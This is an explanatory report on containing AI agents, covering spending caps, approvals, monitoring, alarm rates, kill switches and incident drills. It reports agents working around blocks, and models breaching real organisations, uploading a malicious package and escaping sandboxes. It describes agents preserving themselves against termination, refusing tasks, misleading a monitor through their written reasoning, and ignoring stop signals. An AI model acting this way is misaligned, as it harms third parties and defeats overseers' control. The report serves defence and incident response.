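Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. The shop could store them under a separate account and let the agent's credential add copies but never delete them. The shop can still lose up to a day's orders if it restores from a nightly backup. It must also keep backups for longer than it might take to notice a problem. If it keeps them for seven days and the agent has been corrupting records for ten, every copy contains some of the damage.

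Staged release limits the harm from a faulty update. The shop could update only one of its ten copies for the first week, so that a fault like the repeated refunds would cost £100 a minute instead of £1,000. But small trials miss rare faults. If the updated copy mishandles one conversation in 1,000, the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 conversations. The shop would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Staged release also would not have prevented the late confirmations, because nobody had changed the agent.

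### How a cap limits the loss

Suppose a charity's agent pays volunteers' expenses, and the bank limits it to 10 payments an hour of at most $200 each. If the agent goes wrong and the charity takes three hours to stop it, the most it can lose is

10 payments an hour × $200 × 3 hours = $6,000.

Without the cap, the agent could empty the account. The cap lets the charity calculate in advance the most it could lose for a given response time, whether the cause is a software fault or a thief. If nobody looks until morning, 12 hours later, the charity could lose $24,000.

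The calculation also depends on what exactly the bank's software counts.

| What the bank limits | Most the charity can lose in three hours |
|---|---|
| 10 payments of $200 in any 60 minutes | $6,000 |
| 10 payments of $200 in each hour by the clock | $8,000, because three hours can touch four clock hours |
| 10 payments of $200 an hour for each of ten copies | $60,000 |
| 10 payments an hour of any size | The whole account |
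| $3,000 in total, until a person resets it | $3,000 |

The limit in the last row holds even if nobody responds. The charity could use it alongside the hourly cap, but someone would have to reset it regularly and might do so without checking the payments.

A cap is much less useful against slow losses. A thief who stays just below a cap of $2,000 an hour can take almost $48,000 a day.

### Where to set a cap and what to do when the agent reaches it

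The charity can work backwards from the loss it will accept. If it can bear $6,000 and needs three hours to respond at night, it can cap payments at $2,000 an hour. But suppose volunteers submit 25 claims in the busiest hour, some for the full $200. Paying them all promptly could require a cap of $5,000 an hour, and the charity would then have to stop a faulty agent within 72 minutes to keep the loss within $6,000. If it can't, it has to make some volunteers wait or accept a larger possible loss. The lower cap is probably better here because waiting until morning for expenses does little harm, but a hospital ordering blood might choose the higher one.

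When the agent reaches the cap, the bank can refuse further payments until the next hour. But the agent may look for a way around the block. In another case from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The charity should therefore set one cap on everything of value the agent can give away, including gift cards.

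An hourly cap also lets a faulty agent start again every hour. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by counting blocked actions. According to Anthropic, when the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and prompts the user to decide what to do, or ends the program if no user is present. The charity could likewise let its agent resume the first time it reaches the cap, but require a person to restart it if it reaches the cap again that night.

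TechTarget, in a guide to AI kill switches, recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the software that can stop it. Otherwise, a network fault could leave a malfunctioning agent running with nobody able to reach it. But every network fault then interrupts the agent's work. The charity can tolerate that, provided the software first records any payment already made.

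### Approval and habit

An operator can require a person's approval for any action that can't be undone, but this works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with all permission requests switched off.

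In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those, so having these testers review the commands the check allowed would have blocked few more.

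There is reason to discount the comparison, because Anthropic published it to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product, and because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose. The check also did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

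That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The shop could have a person approve only refunds above £200 and second refunds on the same order, which might come to two or three requests on an ordinary night. Unanswered requests should expire as refusals. The shop could also copy the experiment by occasionally adding a fake request that staff ought to refuse, and counting how many of these staff approve.

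### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented precedent for automatic limits. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the stock market regulator (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary.

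At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts but soon began to resell them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the software sold faster, even though the market had arguably not absorbed what it had already sold. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts in an earlier sale that took account of price and time.

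The E-Mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, it then rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the next three minutes.

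The mutual fund company's software kept selling until about 2.51, while prices were rising. The pause therefore seems to have contained the crash without removing its cause. This is only one event, and buyers might have returned anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

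The selling software did have a rate limit, but the limit was a share of trading volume, which the software's own sales helped to increase. An operator can make the same mistake with an AI agent. If the shop capped refunds at 5% of customers' messages, and a fault caused thousands of customers to write in, the cap would rise when the shop most needed it to stay low.

Other automatic pauses made that afternoon worse. Many trading firms had software that stopped trading after sudden price moves so that staff could assess the risk. Each pause made sense for the firm, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier prices.

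### Halts that came at the wrong time or made pricing harder

No halt covering the whole US stock market took effect during the flash crash. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes how often the industry has changed the triggers for these halts. In 1988 exchanges set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, equal to 12% and 19%. In January 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but the market had risen so much that these were falls of only 5.4% and 8.5%. That October a 4.5% fall halted trading, and after trading resumed, a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers.

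Exchanges then switched to percentage triggers, the lowest at 10%. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the first halt, because that rule did not apply after 2.30 p.m. Since 2012 the triggers have been 7%, 13% and 20%. The shop's cap of 100 refunds an hour could go out of date in the same way if its sales doubled.

After the flash crash, regulators also introduced pauses for individual shares and funds. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund company BlackRock, call 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess the new measures. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. An SEC commissioner quoted by Markets Media cited an estimate that exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange, accounted for about 85% of the halts. Traders normally keep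 such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this safely if trading in either has stopped. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. According to an SEC study reported by The Trade, trading rules and opening procedures made the volatility worse.

The fall began before the halts, however. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) notes that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down more than 5% before regular trading began. Novick and colleagues add that the market worked for most of the day and that the trouble came in the first hour. They wrote for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and so had an interest in playing down doubts about them.

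China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and withdrew them within days. The MWCB Working Group quotes an SEC advisory subcommittee, which saw some evidence that selling in China intensified as prices neared the 7% trigger, because traders wanted to sell before the market closed. This is known as the magnet effect.

The Working Group doubts that the US triggers have this effect. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall halted US trading for 15 minutes. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and although the index fell further on each of those days, it never reached the 13% trigger. This is reasonable evidence that short halts can be harmless, but three of the four came within five minutes of the market opening, which left little time for a rush. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day. China's 7% trigger also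 ended the day's trading, which gives traders more reason to hurry than a 15-minute halt does.

### What carries over to AI agents

A five-second pause helped in 2010 because buyers could return during it. If the shop paused its refund agent for five seconds, the confirmations would still be late when the pause ended. A pause for an AI agent has to last until a person or another program has checked the relevant facts. The shop's software could hold any second refund on the same order until it had checked the first with the payment company. This would have prevented the repeated refunds while letting the agent continue serving other customers.

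The magnet effect depends on traders knowing the trigger and expecting to lose their chance to trade. Customers might similarly rush to claim refunds if they learned that the shop stops paying them after the first 100 each hour. It is unclear whether an AI agent would hurry to finish its work before reaching a cap, but an operator could test this with simulated payments.

The firms that withdrew together in 2010 are a closer parallel, because copies of an agent that have the same limits may all stop at once on an unusual night. If the shop's warehouse and suppliers also rely on agents, those agents may have limits that trip when the shop's agent stops. Operators should therefore check both whether an agent stops and what other systems do when it does.

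An exchange can also halt all trading on its market and cancel trades afterwards, whereas an operator controls only its own accounts and may be unable to reverse a payment. Even exchanges have gaps between their systems. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to halt the related futures by hand, which took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

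## Monitoring that leads to action

Automatic limits stop only the harm their designers foresaw. A thief who stays just below the charity's hourly cap can keep taking money until somebody notices. Noticing depends on monitoring, which means recording what a system does and checking the records for signs of harm. Monitoring speeds up the response only if those signs reach someone who understands them and can stop the system.

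### What an operator can watch

An operator can watch five kinds of signal, which the shoe shop's refund agent illustrates.

| Signal | What it reveals early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their rate | Twenty refunds a minute on a quiet night | One email that discloses a customer's address |
| Use of credentials | The agent's credential opening the payroll system | Wrong refunds that the credential allows |
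| Network traffic | Customer data going to an unfamiliar address | Harm through a permitted connection, such as the one to the payment company |
| Effects on outside systems | More money leaving the account than the shop's records show | Harm that no outsider measures or reports |
| The model's written reasoning | A plan to issue vouchers because refunds are blocked | A mistake the agent doesn't recognise, or a purpose it doesn't write down |

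A rate alarm suits harm that accumulates or multiplies, but it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. According to a news report on Webull, Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

Unusual account use led to OpenAI's alert on 19 July. But in May, OpenAI's agents had built their first message board with credentials the company had given them, so a search for stolen credentials would probably have found nothing.

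Network traffic can reveal a problem before anyone knows what an agent is trying to do. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. The model was using real online accounts and services that the test did not permit. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

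An agent can't easily alter records that outsiders keep, but those records often reveal harm late. In one of the breaches described below, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security software removed it, and 15 computers ran it in that time. Anthropic learned of the upload only when it searched its own records in July.

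Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a task before acting. It is the only one of these signals that can directly state what an agent intends to do next.

### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest breach, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

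In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach. It had happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

In every case, the model's task was to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake in the test environment, which came from an outside company called Irregular, had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

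Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environment was sealed, which helps explain why nobody was looking for real victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automatic reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. It doesn't give the sample size, but if a developer reviews 5% of runs, a breach confined to one run has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, and one repeated in four runs has an 81% chance (0.95⁴). Three of Anthropic's four breaches occurred in one run each, and the other occurred across four runs.

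A network alarm would have been a better safeguard than a larger sample. In an environment that should have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address means something is wrong, so false alarms would be rare. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped and that both companies could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. He also wrote that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic started looking only after another company's disclosure, which supports his point. METR has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

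### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A second, independent check then keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 10,000 |
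| Still flagged after the second check | About 8 | About 100 |

With h harmful actions, n harmless ones, a catch rate c and a wrong-flag rate w,

share of alarms that are real = hc ÷ (hc + nw).

With the detector alone, 9 of 10,009 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 1,000. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, a day's alarms take about 334 hours, which is a day's work for more than 40 people. After the second check, about one in 13 of the remaining alarms is real, and one person can review them all in under four hours. But the second check also means that nearly two of the ten harmful actions go undetected on average, instead of one.

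Because harmful actions are so rare, the workload depends far more on the wrong-flag rate than on the catch rate. Catching every harmful action would add one true alarm a day, while cutting the wrong-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

Anthropic faced this problem on a larger scale after it found the fourth breach. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found them in 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Investigators can take days over such a search, but that would be too slow for a responder at the shoe shop.

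A detector's catch rate also means little without its false-alarm rate. Anthropic's released models come with detectors for cyberattacks. When the company ran them on the first three breaches, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But Anthropic leaves these detectors off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the work the tests require.

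People can also dismiss real alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say whether too many false alarms had made the reviewers less careful, though that is a reasonable suspicion.

### Why two checks are rarely independent

The figure of 100 false alarms is correct only if harmless actions flagged by the first check are no more likely than other harmless actions to be flagged by the second. But the first check flags the harmless actions that look most harmful. If the second check also flags half of them, 5,000 false alarms remain.

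Shared errors also limit how much a second check reduces missed harm. An operator could raise an alarm whenever either check flags an action. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of harmful actions would then miss only 1%, but would also raise about 20,000 false alarms. If both checks miss the same actions, they still miss 10%, the same as one check alone.

Two AI monitors will probably miss many of the same actions if they use the same model, read the same text or rely on the same wrong description of the test. Anthropic wants outside testers to tell a monitor which systems an agent is allowed to access. This should reduce false alarms, but an error in that description will mislead every monitor that receives it.

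Detection rates vary widely even for one developer's monitors. In Anthropic's tests on the first three breaches, the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked between 7% and 66% of the model's actions, depending on the breach. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about half the actions in one breach and about 1% in another. A single flag can expose a breach if somebody reads it, but Anthropic thinks this monitor would probably have missed the breach in which it flagged 1%.

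Published rates can also leave out later steps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often those flags survive later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the filters discard half of those flags, people see only 45% of the attacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) needed a similar clarification three days after publication, because testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, since employees may catch only the obvious cases.

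A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. The shop could have one program read the agent's messages and another compare the agent's refunds with the payment company's records. It should keep both programs and their logs where the agent can't use its credential to change them. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that agents may attack the controls.

### How far written reasoning can be relied on

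Reading what models write is still useful. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive automatic graders, and it saw little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Separately, Anthropic ran a monitor on about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning. But the monitor may miss cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, so 39 could be an undercount.

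A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in the Mythos 5 breach. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted and flagged only about 1% of them. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it the rest of the transcript.

The models' reasoning misled people too. In July Anthropic explained the breaches largely by what the models had written, which was that they thought the real internet was part of the exercise. It then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they said.

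It would also be a mistake to ignore the model's written reasoning altogether, because it is a good basis for raising an alarm, even if it is a poor basis for dismissing one. In another of the breaches, the same monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. An operator can run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, though this adds false alarms.

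A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Developers worry that if they reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it will learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally done such rewarding or penalising in a fraction of its training runs, and it has since added technical safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is also adding detectors that work on a model's internal activity, which might help if the written reasoning becomes less reliable.

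### Getting an alert to someone who can act

Detection helps only if the alert reaches someone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled Anthropic's filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models and stopped the system from recording flagged conversations or sending them to reviewers. An operator can catch such a fault by sending a harmless test alarm every week and checking that a person receives it.

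An alert also has to reach someone who can interpret it and someone authorized to stop the system. If these are different people, it should go to both at once, and then to a named substitute if neither answers within a few minutes. OpenAI's 27 June alarm reached people who investigated it, but they advised letting the evaluation run.

The reader of an alert should not have to reconstruct the situation from logs. At the shoe shop, a useful alert at 1.05 might read:

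> All ten copies of the refund agent have issued a total of 100 refunds, worth £5,000, on 31 orders since 1.00. There are usually about 60 refunds in a whole night, and there was no sale yesterday. The payment company's balance has fallen by the same £5,000, and the loss is growing by £1,000 a minute. You may stop all the copies without asking anyone by cancelling the agent's payment credential through the link below. Customers can wait until morning, but someone will need to take over cancelling unwanted orders before 5.00. The cause is unknown. Payment confirmations have arrived late since 1.00, and there have been no related alerts in the past 30 days. Payments will stop automatically at 1.10 if nobody answers.

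A program can fill in much of this from the agent's one-page record. The alert includes the late confirmations but doesn't identify them as the cause, because a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. The line about related alerts is useful because OpenAI's responders on 5 July might have investigated further if the alert of 27 June had appeared beside the new one.

Responders may also need software to help them read the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before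 an incident.

### OpenAI's monitoring since July 2026

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and plans to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

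eWeek reports that an uncleared alert halts the work immediately. OpenAI's technical report describes something weaker, since a person still has to order the pause. The company is building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page.

Making a pause the default is an improvement because work no longer continues when responders are unsure. But the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. Responders who thought the scanning was part of the test could have called the 27 June alarm false, even though it was correct.

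The two periods add up to an hour, and that hour starts only when the system detects something. An hour would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took more than six hours to get from one server to several clusters, but at the shoe shop it would cost £60,000. OpenAI wrote after the incident that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Anthropic's new real-time detector for its own tests comes closer to that speed, because it blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. That suits a test, where stopping a task by mistake does little harm.

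No outsider has published a test of OpenAI's claim that the new system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The breach began on 11 July, so even if the claim is correct, the page could have come as late as 10 July, two days after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the same settings would have produced that week. That number matters because a system that pages staff constantly would also have paged them before the breach.

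The wider monitoring also requires significant computing power, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*, so smaller operators may be unable to copy it in full.

In a fairer test, outsiders would plant simulated incidents in ordinary work without warning the monitoring team. The outsiders could then count how many incidents led to a pause within the hour, and how many false alarms staff received in the same period.

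## Stopping the system, checking that it has stopped and restarting it

An order to stop an agent is only useful if it ends the agent's ability to act. An agent works in a loop. An ordinary program sends a description of the situation to an AI model, the model returns an action, and the program carries it out through a tool, such as one that issues refunds. The program then sends the result back to the model to get the next action. The tool usually needs a credential and a network connection, and the program and the model both run on computers. A responder can break the loop at any of these points, but each break leaves different parts running.

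### Six places to stop an agent

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the responder has already logged in.

| Where to stop it | Speed | Side effects | What the responder must know | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Seconds | The agent can't do one kind of work | Every tool that could cause the same harm | The agent, with its other tools |
| Credentials | Seconds, but open sessions may last an hour or more | Anyone who shares the credential loses access too | Which credentials the agent has, including any it found | Open sessions, and anything using another credential |
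| Network access | Seconds to minutes | Other systems on the same connection fail, perhaps including the monitoring | Which machines the agent uses and what else they serve | Work on the machine itself, and copies elsewhere |
| Running processes (programs in operation) | Seconds for each machine | Half-finished work, and loss of whatever was in memory | Where every copy runs and what restarts it | Scheduled jobs, and programs the agent started |
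| Model service | Seconds to minutes | Every agent using the same account stops | Whether the agent switches to a backup model | Commands the model has already given |
| Hardware | Minutes if someone is on site, longer otherwise | Everything on the machine stops, and data may be damaged | Which machines to turn off and what depends on them | Copies on other machines |

Blocking a tool is the least disruptive option, but it works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, while a newer model that could work on a task for a long time often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Operators should therefore retest their tool blocks after upgrading an agent's model.

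Cancelling a credential is usually the best first step, because it affects every copy that uses the credential, including copies the responder doesn't know about.

Cutting network connections can affect more systems than people expect. In June 2025 a routine update accidentally removed the network connections of some of OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%, and the service fully recovered 13 hours after the trouble began. In another outage, one faulty firewall rule blocked all traffic. OpenAI had advised staff to test new rules first in a mode that doesn't enforce them, but nothing made them do so. An operator can write its emergency network rule in advance and run it in such a mode for a week to find out what else it would cut off.

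Halting processes works on machines the operator controls, but an agent may be using someone else's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face launched the attack from a sandbox hosted by Modal, a cloud company. A Modal customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. Even if OpenAI had halted every process on its own machines, a program the agents had left in that sandbox could have kept running.

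Stopping the model service has a similar limitation. The agent can't make new decisions, but if the model's last command was to delete 10,000 files one by one, the deletion continues.

### The order of action

Most responders should work through these steps in order:

1. Withdraw access. Cancel the agent's credentials and any others it could have reached, and end open sessions.
2. Cut connections between the agent's machines and everything else.
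3. Halt the processes, beginning with any program that restarts the agent automatically.
4. Preserve the logs by copying them to a place the agent could never reach, and switch off automatic deletion.
5. Look for whatever the agent left behind, such as copies of itself, scheduled jobs, new accounts, saved keys and notes to other agents.

The first two steps stop most of the harm without destroying evidence. Halting a process erases its memory, which may hold the only record of what the agent was about to do. Once the agent has no access or connections, the responder usually has a few minutes to save a copy of the machine before halting it. But if the agent is destroying files on its own machine, cancelled credentials won't stop it, so the responder should halt it first and accept the loss of evidence.

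People are most likely to skip the fifth step, because by then the emergency seems to be over. OpenAI's responders preserved the storage of the service they took offline on 5 July, and two weeks later other agents used keys from that storage to regain control. Agents may also leave things on websites that the operator doesn't own. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that posted messages on a public wiki, including some about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that the page would last longer.

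### Checking that the agent has stopped

The responder should look for evidence the agent could not have produced, such as the payment company's record of the last refund. She can also try the cancelled credential and check that the payment company refuses it.

She then has to keep watching for long enough. If the agent has left behind a job that runs once a day at a time she doesn't know, she has only a 1 in 24 chance of catching it in an hour. It's better to list every scheduled job on the agent's machines and then watch for at least a full day, or longer if the business has weekly jobs.

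Operators can also wrongly conclude that an agent failed to get out. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found that it had misinterpreted some alerts about agents trying to reach the internet. In some cases, it assumed that an agent had failed to get out because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, although the agent's requests had gone to outside services. Responders need to know whether anything left the system, and they can find out only from a network log.

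### Timing a kill switch from start to finish

A supplier may demonstrate a kill switch that halts an agent in five seconds, but the operator needs to know the time from the agent's first harmful action to the last effect on any outside system. Suppose a hotel chain's booking agent starts cancelling guests' rooms at night, and the chain's kill switch revokes the agent's credential. A drill for this case might go like this.

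| Step | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm goes off | 4 | 4 |
| The first person on call doesn't answer, and the second does | 6 | 10 |
| She opens her laptop and logs in with a code from her phone | 4 | 14 |
| She reads the agent's record and decides to stop it | 3 | 17 |
| She asks a manager for access to the control and gets it | 7 | 24 |
| She cancels the credential | 1 | 25 |
| The booking system continues to accept a session that is already open | 10 | 35 |
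| Cancellations already in the queue go through | 2 | 37 |

Using the control took one minute out of 37, so a faster control would hardly help. The hotel could save seven minutes by giving everyone on call access to the control in advance, and up to six by ringing both people at once. Having the booking system check the credential at every request would save another ten. Together, these changes would cut the total to about 14 minutes, and none of them involves AI.

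The hotel should run this drill at night with whoever is on call, because an afternoon drill with the engineer who built the control would skip half the steps in the table. It should also plan around the slow drill times. If nine drills take 14 minutes and the tenth takes an hour because the responder's phone is flat, the average is under 19 minutes, but guests would still lose their rooms for an hour in a real incident as slow as the tenth drill.

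### Stop signals that the model has to obey

Some AI models have resisted being shut down in experiments, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. A payment company can refuse a cancelled credential whatever the agent does, but the agent could ignore a message telling it to stop.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how often agents obey such messages. Their test, KillBench, covers situations where a person wants to stop somebody else's agent but controls only what it reads, such as when the agent visits that person's website. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful instructions, for tasks such as collecting people's personal details or scanning a site for security weaknesses, and put a stop signal in the second page each agent opened. They counted a signal as successful if the agent stopped as soon as it met the signal, before doing anything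 harmful. They excluded agents that had already refused the task. They also tested the signals on 250 harmless tasks, of which agents completed 78.7% without a signal.

| Signal in the web page | Harmful runs it stopped, on average | Harmless tasks agents still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text that software refined by trial and error to convince the model that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
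| A direct command to stop, written as a prompt injection | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters that software optimised to trigger refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The best combination of signal, agent and model stopped 98% of harmful runs, but agents using the Gemma4 model stopped only 8.9% of the time across all four signals. When an agent had instructions to ignore stop signals, the refined text worked in 16.4% of runs and the direct command in 7.7%. This was the closest the test came to an agent that resists, and both rates are too low for a responder to rely on.

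The signals also disrupt many legitimate agents. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website and ten of them are malicious. At the rates for GPT-5.2, the only model tested on harmless tasks, the refined text would stop about five of the ten. It would also prevent about 560 of the other 990 from finishing tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only on sensitive pages, such as payment pages, which would reduce this disruption.

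KillBench made sure that every agent still running saw the signal, whereas a real agent might never open the page. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and did not measure whether the harm happened. They also left out other ways of stopping an agent from outside, such as blocking its tools or cutting off the model service. The results are therefore a reason to doubt stop messages, but not evidence against cancelling credentials.

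### Incident response inside the agent

*AIR* builds incident response into the agent's own loop. A developer writes rules in plain language, each naming the tool that triggers it, what counts as an incident and how to repair the damage. One rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files remain exposed there. After each use of a tool named in a rule, the agent's model checks the agent's environment and decides whether an incident has happened. If so, the agent makes the repair and abandons the original task.

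The researchers tested this with GPT-5 agents that wrote code, acted in a simulated household or used a web browser. The totals across their categories of risk follow.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 in repairable categories |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The coding agent's perfect repair score covers just over a fifth of its incidents. The rest fell into categories that the researchers treated as irreversible, such as posting a private file online. For those, *AIR* could at most write a rule against repeating the action.

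On average, the agents recognised an incident in 7 to 12 seconds and dealt with it in another 11 to 26 seconds, by which time a person might not have started to respond. But the check comes after the action, so it would have been too late to stop a single command from deleting a database. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer in the two settings where the researchers measured this. They raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging, but a system that wrongly flagged 3.5% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.965⁸⁵).

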